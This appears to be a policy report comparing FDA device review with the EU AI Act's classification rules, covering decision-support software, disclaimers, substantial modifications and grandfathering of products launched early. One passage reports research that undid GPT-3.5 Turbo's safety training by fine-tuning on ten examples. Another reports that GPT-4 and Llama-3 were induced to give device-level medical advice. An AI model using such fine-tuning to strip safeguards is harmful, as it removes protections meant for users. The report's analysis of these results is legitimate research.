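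A program that warns about two drugs taken together can meet all four. It shows the doctor the prescriptions, names the interaction and links to the evidence, so the doctor can decide whether the warning matters for this patient. That review is a real safeguard, so it makes sense to regulate the program more lightly than one whose reasoning nobody can check.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder case. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, to predict sepsis from patients' records. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A doctor could see the score and ignore it, but could hardly have worked out why the model gave it or known which patients without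 alerts to examine.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review the basis for an alert before acting on it. In 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo route. So two products for the same disease reached hospitals with very different amounts of official review.

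Even an unhurried reviewer may follow the software too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an expert who can overrule software will reliably do so when it is wrong, although software that reads mammograms can't use the exemption itself because it analyses images.

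The FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in January 2026, on the same day as its wellness policy. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA had expected a program to offer several options, on the theory that a single answer steers the doctor more strongly. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against a program that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Software should not have to add worse options to a correct answer, but the maker is the first to decide whether only one answer is appropriate, and a single answer gives the reviewer less to compare.

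General-purpose language models fit the four conditions badly, because their output changes with the question. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 could be induced to give decision support that the FDA would treat as a device function. Both models readily gave it across a range of medical scenarios. A developer may sincerely sell such a model as a reference tool for doctors, and the model may still perform a device function for some questions.

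### Chatbots that "do not diagnose"

The exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot for patients needs another way to avoid device regulation. Developers usually rely on a statement that the chatbot gives information and does not diagnose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not for diagnosis or treatment. Users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps.

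That statement would probably not be enough if the FDA contested it. The agency rejected WHOOP's disclaimer because of what the product did, and a chatbot that reads a patient's blood results and suggests a likely illness does something close to diagnosis. But the agency has long declined to enforce device rules against some low-risk patient software. Its examples include an app that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A developer can argue that its chatbot is a more fluent version of that app, though unlike a checklist, a chatbot also answers follow-up questions, weighs a person's medical history and may talk a worried user out of seeking care.

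A disclaimer could still protect users if it appeared with the answer and led them to check it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same medical questions to successive generations of language models and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A company can therefore keep the disclaimer in its terms of service, where it may help with a regulator, while the product's answers read like a doctor's.

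In Europe, the Medical Devices Regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, and general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. A symptom checker that its maker offers for diagnosis is a device, but a general assistant that answers the same question may not be. The AI Act does little to close this gap. The European Commission notes that Article 6(1) does not extend product laws to products they don't already cover, so a chatbot that falls outside device law does not become high-risk through the AI Act's medical-device route. It could still be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients.

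### What the Commission's draft says about broad descriptions

According to the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the May draft ended on 23 July 2026, a month later than first announced, and the guidelines have yet to be formally adopted. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the draft remains the best evidence of how the Commission reads the Act.

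Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies in particular when the system is capable of them and they are reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the materials.

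This prevents a provider from gaining a lighter tier just by saying little, but it is open to legal challenge. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats foreseeable misuse separately. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission says a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. A provider could argue that the Commission treats silence as a specification and foreseeable use as intended use. The Commission could reply that a company advertising a tool for every office task has specified hiring, because hiring is an office task. That seems right for a product whose sales material mentions personnel departments, but less convincing for a general assistant whose maker has never thought about asylum applications.

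Legislators can write a rule that does not depend only on the purpose a provider states. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to create such output. Even a provider that calls its product a photo editor breaks the rule if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

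A similar test for high-risk systems would catch more disguised products, but it would also make providers block ordinary tasks that resemble listed ones. An image generator loses little value by refusing to undress people in photographs, whereas a writing assistant would be far less useful if it refused to comment on any essay or CV. This is a good reason to keep purpose as the main test in Annex III, even though firms can manipulate it.

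The Commission treats components that together shape a decision as one system, as with the job-application tool sold in modules. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called this especially helpful for AI agents, which increasingly work in linked groups.

The outcome is less clear when the parts come from different firms. Suppose an employer connects one company's CV reader to another's skills database and asks a general-purpose agent to recommend whom to interview. The combined system has a high-risk purpose, but perhaps none of the three suppliers intended it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that intended purpose and risk classification are harder to discern for general-purpose and agentic systems. The employer may be the only one who knows what the combined system is for.

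### An education product sold as a general-purpose model

Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate what students have learned. Suppose a company sells schools a chatbot that it calls a general-purpose assistant. Its brochure shows a teacher using it to grade thirty essays, but its terms of service forbid using it to assess students. On the Commission's reading, this system is high-risk because the brochure promotes the use that the terms forbid.

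If the brochure instead showed lesson plans and letters to parents, and every other document excluded grading, the company could probably stay in the lighter tier. Grading would then be misuse, and a school that used the chatbot for it anyway might take on the provider's duties. The company's position would be even stronger if the chatbot refused to grade essays, though the draft's passage on broad descriptions calls for consistent wording and does not require a technical block.

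That leaves a fairly easy way to avoid the high-risk tier. A company can state in all its documents that its product is not for grading, sell it to thousands of schools, and avoid investigating signs of grading, such as a rise in usage at the end of term. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council gave companies another reason to use such wording. A provider that clearly rules out turning its system into a high-risk one no longer has to give technical help and documents to a customer who does so. This is fair to a company whose customers ignore its instructions, but it also rewards a company that expects them to.

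Article 6 classifies AI systems, and a general-purpose AI model is not a system on its own. A developer that only supplies a model to a maker of school software can therefore say that the software maker is the provider of the grading system. Once the developer adds a chat window, it is offering a system, even if it calls the product a "model" on the invoice. Cases in between are harder, such as when a developer supplies the model with an essay-marking template or lets teachers share their own grading instructions in a public gallery. A template is good evidence of purpose if the developer wrote and advertised it, and weaker evidence if a teacher uploaded it, at least until the developer starts to recommend it.

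An authority could start with the sales presentation, because a salesperson has to tell a school what it would be paying for. Sending the chatbot test requests would show whether it grades essays, but not whether the company intended it to.

### A decision tool described as advice

Annex III also covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The European Commission gives almost no weight to a provider telling banks that its score is "advisory" and that a loan officer always decides. A person's involvement does not change the system's purpose, so a tool that evaluates creditworthiness is still covered. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason its system is not high-risk.

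The law firm Freshfields notes that human involvement may still support an argument under the Article 6(3) filter that a system does only limited or preparatory work. That argument would fail for a credit score, because scoring people's finances is profiling, but it might succeed for a program that only checks whether an applicant has attached three payslips.

The Court of Justice considered a similar defence in a 2023 data-protection case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the banks using its credit scores made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise SCHUFA and the bank could each have denied responsibility, because one didn't make the lending decision and the other didn't calculate the score. The ruling doesn't interpret the AI Act, but it suggests that the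 Court would be unsympathetic to this defence from a provider if users nearly always follow its system's advice.

A provider can also change whom it says its tool evaluates. The listed credit use covers natural persons, so a tool that assesses only companies, from their accounts and business data, is not high-risk. If the provider also intends the tool to evaluate individuals, it is covered, even if most of the customers' borrowers are companies. In the Commission's view, a tool also stays outside the listed use when it evaluates an owner who backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A provider could therefore market a "business credit" tool that examines an owner's personal finances in detail. Lenders need to know whether a guarantor can pay, but the owner may lose the loan because of a personal score that the high-risk duties never covered.

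The draft is less clear about tools that influence a decision without scoring anyone. A program might put an applicant's missed payments at the top of the page and regular savings at the bottom. The provider could call this formatting, though the order may affect the loan officer as much as a score would. Records of how often officers depart from the program's apparent suggestion would help settle the question, but the provider must classify the system before it goes on the market, when no such records exist. An authority would therefore need to test the interface on loan officers or wait for evidence from use.

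### A safety function described as optimisation

An AI component in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. This gives a provider a reason to say that the component saves energy or improves comfort. Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it either has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or may endanger people or property if it fails or malfunctions.

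The provider writes the product's purpose, so it largely controls the result of the purpose test. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on how the product behaves. The European Commission illustrates the difference with heating. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only learns when the family is at home is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a larger bill. A lift's door controller can be a safety component even if the provider describes it as a way to move passengers efficiently, because a fault may injure someone.

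The Commission wrote these examples before the July 2026 amendment, which left the failure test in the definition and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes purely non-safety functions such as optimisation, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if failure "would endanger health and safety". Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the other condition for high-risk status if it needs a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

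The gas-burning example should therefore be classified the same way under the new text. A provider can't move a dangerous controller into a lower risk class by calling it an optimiser, or by choosing to certify the product itself where product law allows that for firms that follow harmonised standards. The Commission's draft treats self-certification as a choice of procedure, which does not change the risk class.

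Providers can still argue about whether a system's failure would be dangerous enough to count. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger but sets no probability, and the amendment's "would endanger" may sound stricter than the draft's "could". Article 6(1b) also omits the definition's words "of persons or property", so a provider whose optimiser could wreck an empty building but was unlikely to hurt anyone might argue that the optimiser is no longer a safety component. An authority would have a good answer, since the definition still mentions property, but neither side can be certain until a court rules.

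A provider can also change the design. If it adds a separate mechanical valve that shuts off the gas whenever the burner malfunctions, a fault in the AI system may no longer endanger anyone, and the component may then belong in the lighter tier. An authority would need the engineering records to know whether the valve works independently of the AI system and catches every dangerous fault. The main evidence will usually be the provider's own analysis of possible failures, and a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk tier has a reason to leave out failures that weaken its case.

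## When does a changed product have to be classified again?

If next year's model of the gas burner omits the separate shut-off valve to save money, a fault in the AI controller could again start a fire, and the controller would no longer belong in the lighter tier. Device law and the AI Act both require a new assessment after some changes, but the manufacturer usually decides first whether its change requires one.

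### The FDA's test for a changed device

A firm needs a new 510(k) for a cleared device if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Significant improvements count too, so a firm that redesigns a pump to fix a dangerous fault will probably need clearance for the new design. This gives patients some protection if the redesign is flawed, but it also delays repairs that work.

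FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) takes firms through the decision roughly as follows:

1. The firm asks whether it is making the change in order to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
2. If not, it assesses what else the change might do. A new sterilisation method, for example, may weaken the plastic.
3. It tests the changed device. A bad result can overturn a decision not to file, but a good one cannot excuse a firm whose risk assessment pointed to filing.
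4. It compares the device with the version that the FDA last cleared, and counts all the changes since then together.

The last step guards against small changes adding up within a single product, as they do across successive products in predicate creep. Suppose a firm lengthens the delay before a pump's alarm by two seconds in each of five updates. The fifth update looks minor compared with the fourth, but the alarm now sounds ten seconds later than in the version the FDA reviewed.

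FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out four questions about a change, and they apply even if the developer calls it a "tweak" or a "hot fix". A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the cleared specification, usually needs no new 510(k). A change probably does need one if it creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared version did not control, or if it could significantly affect clinical performance.

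Manufacturers and the FDA have long disagreed about what counts as a "significant" change. When the FDA proposed new guidance in 2011, manufacturers complained that it would multiply the number of submissions. Congress passed legislation in 2012 withdrawing the draft, according to the law firm Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes* (2017). In its 2017 guidance, the FDA says it made no significant change of policy, so the threshold is still close to the one it described in 1997.

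### A memo that stays in the building

A firm that decides it doesn't need a new 510(k) writes down its reasons and keeps them on file without sending them to anyone. The industry, including the consultancy Innolitics, calls this record a "letter to file". Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* advises that the record should let an FDA investigator understand what changed and why the firm did not submit a 510(k). If an investigator disagrees with the decision, the firm may have been selling an uncleared device for years.

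The arrangement is sensible for most changes, since the FDA doesn't want to be told about every new resistor on a circuit board. A firm's next 510(k) for the device should also describe earlier changes to anything the first submission covered, which lets reviewers catch up. But a firm that answers every change with another letter to file never submits that next 510(k). Because the letters are not public, outsiders can't count them or estimate how many are wrong.

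### Olympus's sealed channel

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, often to treat a blocked bile duct. A small lever at the tip, the elevator, steers their instruments. In older Olympus scopes, the wire that moves the elevator ran through an open channel that hospital staff had to clean. Olympus sealed that channel in a new model, the TJF-Q180V, which it began selling in the United States in 2010 after judging that the redesign needed no new 510(k).

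The FDA later disagreed, and Olympus applied for clearance in 2014. By then, hospitals in several countries had traced drug-resistant infections to duodenoscopes. Newmarker reported in the trade magazine MD+DI that the FDA disclosed the missing clearance only in early 2015, after news of the outbreaks had spread. The agency let Olympus keep selling the scope while it reviewed the late application. In 2016, a US Senate committee report linked scopes with sealed channels to at least 250 infections worldwide.

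That January, the FDA cleared a modified version with a tighter seal. Citeline's *FDA Clears Redesigned Olympus Duodenoscope As Olympus Readies To Replace Old Scopes* says the changes were meant to reduce the risk of bacterial infection. That suggests leakage into the channel was part of the problem.

It is less clear that a review in 2010 would have prevented the outbreaks. Reviewers could have asked Olympus to prove that staff could clean the new tip, which was the obvious concern. But the elevator is hard to clean on any duodenoscope, and the FDA ordered Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax to study their scopes after sale. Olympus may also have believed that its redesign fell below the threshold.

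The company eventually pleaded guilty to three criminal counts and paid an $80 million fine because, the FDA explained, it had not properly reported infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. The fine therefore doesn't show what penalty a firm would face for wrongly relying on a doubtful letter to file.

### Fifty changes to a pacemaker

Devices with premarket approval (PMA) get closer attention. Their makers send the FDA a "supplement" for each significant change, so an official at least knows about it. "Panel-track" supplements, typically for a new use, require clinical data. "180-day" supplements cover major design changes, and "real-time" supplements cover minor ones. Most manufacturing changes need only a 30-day notice.

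Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, traced pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants from 1979 to 2012. The FDA's 77 original approvals led to 5,829 supplements, a median of 50 per approval. Of the 180-day supplements from the last three years of that period, 23% included new clinical data. According to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*, most of the new models doctors were implanting had reached the market as changes to older ones.

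Two of those changes produced faulty leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis entered the market as a major design change and St Jude Medical's Riata as a minor one, both through supplements to approvals from the mid-1990s. Surgeons had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients before the makers recalled Fidelis in 2007 and Riata in 2011. They recalled them because the leads kept failing, and several patients died.

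*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) examined 373 devices approved from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021, these devices had accumulated 10,776 supplements, of which only 132 were panel-track. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall.

The statistical model used the square root of a device's accumulated supplements, so the 28% does not compound from one supplement to the next. The percentages also don't prove that the changes caused problems. A popular device may attract both more improvements and more complaints, and a firm that discovers a fault may file a supplement to fix it. But in some individual cases, the change itself appears to have caused the problem. In 2010 the FDA approved a new design for the "bend relief", a protective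 sleeve, on the HeartMate II heart pump. Two years later the pump had a Class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose.

Dubin and colleagues also found that 61% of design changes went through the real-time route for minor changes, although design was the most common cause of recalls. So a regulator may review changes too lightly even when it sees all of them.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

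An AI developer may want to retrain its software every few months, which fits badly with a review that takes four or five. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The firm can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The agency's guidance for AI devices asks for three things:

- **A description of the changes.** The firm lists specific modifications that it intends to make.
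- **A protocol.** This explains how the firm will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve.
- **An impact assessment.** The firm weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The maker of a program that finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner. Under the plan, the maker can release the new version only if it finds at least as many nodules as the cleared one and raises no more false alarms. A version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals.

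The plan doesn't cover a new intended use or any change that the firm did not describe. If the maker of the nodule program wanted it to detect pneumonia as well, the ordinary test would apply. Revising the plan usually requires a new submission too. Congress also prevented one form of predicate creep by requiring a competitor that cites the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version from before the planned changes.

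The firm still runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, as with a letter to file. But it must set the pass mark beforehand and get the FDA's agreement, so an inspector has a definite standard to check against. By 2025, only dozens of the more than 1,200 AI devices on the FDA's list had a plan, though the number has probably grown since.

### What the AI Act calls a substantial modification

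Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment.

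The same article makes an exception for systems that go on learning after sale. Changes to such a system do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is much like the FDA's change control plan, but in most cases no official has to approve it. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, so they both write and approve the plan. If an AI medical device needs assessment by a notified body, that body would see the plan.

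A provider therefore has a reason to describe its planned changes broadly. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants might write that the system "adapts its criteria to each employer's preferences", and later claim that this covered almost any change. An authority could reasonably reject that claim, because a sentence that general doesn't determine any particular change in advance, and the Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of how the system will stay compliant.

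Small changes could also add up. The FDA explicitly tells manufacturers to count them together. The Act does not, but its definition refers to the initial assessment, so the natural reading is that the provider should compare the system with the version it assessed rather than with the previous release.

The definition helps less with systems in the lighter tier, which never had a conformity assessment. If a provider adds a score to a program that used to only convert CVs to one format, the program becomes high-risk because its purpose has changed. But the Act sets no schedule for checking for such changes. A provider that relied on the Article 6(3) filter in 2028 could easily still be using the same written assessment after three years of updates.

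### When someone else becomes the provider

Customers and resellers change products too. Article 25 turns a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

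An employer that sets up a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants would be in the third situation. It would take on duties written for software companies, such as keeping technical documentation and running a quality management system, and many employers would not know how to fulfil them.

The original provider stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must still help the new provider with documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a change.

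Developers could also use Article 25 to shift the high-risk duties to their customers. A developer could ship its assistant with a scoring function switched off and leave customers to switch it on. Each customer would then appear to be the party that changed the purpose, though an authority might answer that a developer who builds and maintains a scoring function intends people to use it.

### Launching before the deadline

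A system that is on the market before the high-risk duties begin may avoid them for years. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to such a system only if its design changes significantly on or after the date the duties begin, which is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

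The exemption also covers copies sold after the cutoff date. According to the amending regulation, one unit lawfully on the market before then is enough to protect later units of "the same type and model", as long as the design stays the same. So a company could sell its CV-ranking tool to a single employer on 1 December 2027 and to a thousand others the following year, without doing any of the work that the high-risk tier requires. A competitor that launched a similar tool on 3 December 2027 would have to do all of that work.

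A decent argument for the exemption is that without it, companies would have to withdraw or rebuild products that were lawful when designed, and hospitals and employers would lose tools they depend on.

But the rule rewards companies for launching early and then changing little. In December 2026, a provider of an Annex III system has almost a year left to put one unit on the market, even if the system is unfinished. After that, it has a reason to avoid improvements. Suppose it discovers in 2029 that its tool ranks older applicants too low, and that only a redesign would fix this. The redesign could make the whole Act apply to the tool. The provider could avoid that outcome by leaving the fault in place, although discrimination law would still apply.

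It is uncertain how much a provider can change an exempt system without losing the exemption. The 2024 Act's recitals equate a significant change in design with a substantial modification. The definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. Its provider therefore can't easily defend a change as planned, and has to argue that the change was too small to matter.

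Companies may have less reason to launch early if large customers insist on compliant products, or if AI software from 2027 looks very dated by 2030. But a company could keep the old version on sale as a cheap alternative to a new, compliant one. To challenge the old version's exemption, an authority would need to know exactly what the company was selling on the cut-off date, but an exempt system does not have to be in the EU database. The best evidence would be a dated copy of the software or, failing that, release notes and the first customer's contract.

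### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The rules so far concern AI systems. Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who bears them when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

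For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the line is at 1×10^25. Suppose a company retrains it three times, using 0.9×10^25 operations each time.

| Retraining | Share of the original's compute | Running total | Share of all compute used before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 60% | 23% |
| Third | 30% | 90% | 19% |

Each step uses less than a third of the original training compute, but together the steps use 90% of it. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and seem to have no express rule for adding several modifications together. Under the FDA's approach, which compares a device with the last cleared version, the company would exceed the one-third threshold at the second step.

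The Commission could still reach the same result, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and three rounds of retraining by one company for one product look like a single modification made in stages. The case is harder if three companies each do one round. The second company might treat the model it received as the original, and the baseline would then grow at every step, as in the last column.

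The original model's training compute may also be secret. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier then uses a threshold of about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes such risk. All three rounds would be well above that threshold. Such a modifier would be better off if the developer published the original's training compute.

Few companies can afford even one of these rounds, so splitting a modification into smaller ones is probably a minor problem for now. A bigger problem is that a modification can matter a great deal while using almost no compute. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. The guidelines' underlying test, a significant change in capabilities or risk, might cover that modification, but it would fall far below the one-third compute threshold.

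### New tools, new prompts and a different model underneath

Many AI products now change without further training. For example, an agent that schedules job interviews does a clerical task, which should keep it out of the high-risk tier. Its developer might connect it to the folder of applications so that it can find telephone numbers, and later instruct it to offer the earliest slots to the strongest candidates. The agent would then be evaluating applicants, which is a high-risk use, even though its model has not changed.

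Adding a tool and a sentence of instructions uses no training compute, so it can't trigger the one-third rule. It can change the product's classification under Article 6, which is based on purpose. But the engineers may see the change as routine maintenance, and nobody may think to ask a lawyer. If an employer wrote the instructions itself, Article 25 could make the employer the provider.

Replacing the underlying model raises the opposite problem, because the product's purpose stays the same but its behaviour may change. Many companies build products on a model that another firm runs, and they have to switch when that firm retires it. If the product is a high-risk tool that ranks applicants, its provider will have tested the old model for accuracy and bias, and can hardly know that the new one complies without repeating those tests. The provider could plan for the switch in its first assessment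 by specifying the tests that any replacement must pass. It is unclear whether this would describe a model that doesn't exist yet in enough detail.

A company could also lose an exemption under Article 111(2) if its supplier forces it to switch models. A company that runs its own copy of a model can leave it unchanged indefinitely, so the exemption may be most useful to companies that don't depend on an outside supplier.

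In the United States, replacing the model in a cleared medical device would probably require a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect clinical performance. The FDA warns that even "infrastructure" changes, which are not meant to alter what a device does, can have unexpected effects.

Some agents change without an update because they store memories of earlier tasks and adjust to feedback. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this behavioural drift and ask where expected adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. They found that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on this by early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

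That strong conclusion depends on the word "untraceable", but a provider can test for changes. It could keep 200 old applications, record how the agent ranked them at the time of the first assessment, and have it rank them again every month. If the order shifts, something has changed, whether a prompt, a tool, the model or the agent's own memory. The provider would still have to decide how large a shift is too large, preferably before seeing the first result.

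## What did attempts to reform device classification achieve?

American reformers have spent decades trying to tighten the 510(k) route, but Congress has kept its equivalence test. European lawmakers went further in 2017 with a device law that moved a lot of software into higher classes. They then postponed the change for products already on sale, and the European Commission now proposes to reverse part of it.

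### Clearing the Class III backlog

Congress intended all Class III devices to go through premarket approval (PMA) eventually. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA had cleared devices of 24 Class III types through the lighter 510(k) route. These submissions were more likely than those for Class I and II devices to involve implants, life-sustaining products or significant risks to patients. By October 2008 the FDA had moved four of the types to Class II. Makers of the other 20 could still use the 510(k) route, 18 years after Congress had told the agency to deal with them. FDA officials agreed that the work was important but gave GAO no date for finishing it.

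GAO recommended that the FDA decide quickly, type by type, whether to lower a device's class or require PMAs. The agency began in 2009 with 26 types. In 2011 it promised to finish by the end of 2012, and in 2014 it set a new goal of mid-2015. According to GAO, it finished in December 2019. The FDA began to require PMAs for metal-on-metal hip replacements in 2016, six years after DePuy's recall.

The delay was partly procedural, because the FDA at first had to issue a full regulation for each decision. Congress allowed it to issue a simpler order instead from 2012, but the work still took seven more years. The decisions did not always bring stricter review, since makers of device types moved to Class II continued to use the 510(k) route.

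### Advice to replace the equivalence test

In 2009 the FDA also asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that the route could not become a real check on safety as long as a firm only had to match an earlier device. It did not determine whether the route helped or hindered innovation, because the necessary information did not exist. It advised Congress to replace the route for Class II devices with a system that would check safety and effectiveness before and after sale.

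The committee did not specify what evidence the new system should require. It wanted the FDA to gather data first, including data on the cost and effectiveness of the PMA process. It also saw no public-health crisis, and stressed that it was not calling any device on the market unsafe. This caution was fair given the poor data, but it made the committee's advice easier to reject. Congress would have had to replace a familiar system with one that nobody had yet designed, without proof that the old one was doing widespread harm.

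In a press release that July, the FDA said the route "should not be eliminated". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, praised parts of the report but "strongly" disagreed with its main recommendation, according to Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*. Congress left the equivalence test in place when it next amended device law in 2012.

The FDA had said it was already pursuing two reforms. It had drafted guidance on when a changed device needs a new 510(k), but Congress withdrew the draft the following year. It was also working through the Class III backlog, which it cleared seven years late.

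### From newer predicates to better ones

In November 2018 the FDA's leaders announced a more modest plan to get firms to compare their products with more modern ones. Almost 20% of devices cleared through the 510(k) route relied on a predicate more than ten years old, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to modernize medical device approval process*. Healio's *FDA announces plans to modernize 510(k) pathway for medical devices* (2018) reported that the agency was considering a public list of devices cleared on older predicates. Age alone does not make a predicate invalid, so the FDA would have relied on embarrassment to get firms to choose newer ones.

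The FDA dropped its focus on the age of predicate devices after public comments. Its 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, acknowledges that an older implant may have years of safety data, while recent software may have better security features.

A list based on age would also have missed many of the chains that worried critics, such as those of surgical meshes that traced back to products from before 1976 but cited fairly recent predicates. Everhart and colleagues found slightly more recalls among devices with newer predicates, so encouraging firms to cite the newest products might not have made devices safer.

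The 2023 draft asks a firm to identify the predicates it could lawfully use, then narrow the list by four criteria. The chosen predicate should:

- have reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods;
- perform at least as safely and as well as expected;
- have no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- have no recall linked to its design.

A mesh maker that followed this advice would avoid citing a product that a competitor had recalled for a design fault. But the draft does not change the law, so the firm could still cite the recalled product. The FDA hoped to make the choice of predicates easier to see by having the public summary of each 510(k) describe their characteristics.

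Three years later, the FDA's page for the guidance still marks it as a draft that is not for implementation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on a list headed "under construction" rather than on either of the two priority lists. Two companion drafts from 2023, on clinical data and on evidence for implants, were on the same list. The agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). These projects may improve the review of particular products, but firms still have to pass the same equivalence test.

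The FDA has been under pressure to work faster. It agreed with industry to cut the average 510(k) decision time from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027, according to MedTech Dive. The average has risen instead. The next agreement will focus on consistent reviews rather than shorter ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

### Is the lighter route a good bargain?

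The 510(k) route is easier to defend than the hip and mesh cases might suggest, because most devices that use it are variations on existing products. GAO estimated that 86% of the Class II and III devices cleared from 2005 to 2007 had the same technological characteristics as a device already on the market. Requiring a clinical trial for every small change, such as a slightly longer catheter, would cost a great deal, and doctors would learn little from the results.

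The FDA could not give every device a full review. It cleared 3,173 devices through the 510(k) route in 2017. Reviewing them at 1,200 hours each, the Supreme Court's 1996 figure for a premarket approval, would have taken about 3.8 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,900 people. Patients would have waited longer for improved products, and some small firms would have run out of money. Fewer than 1% of 510(k) devices have a Class I recall within nine years, which seems a small drawback compared with the workload, delays and business failures that full reviews would have caused.

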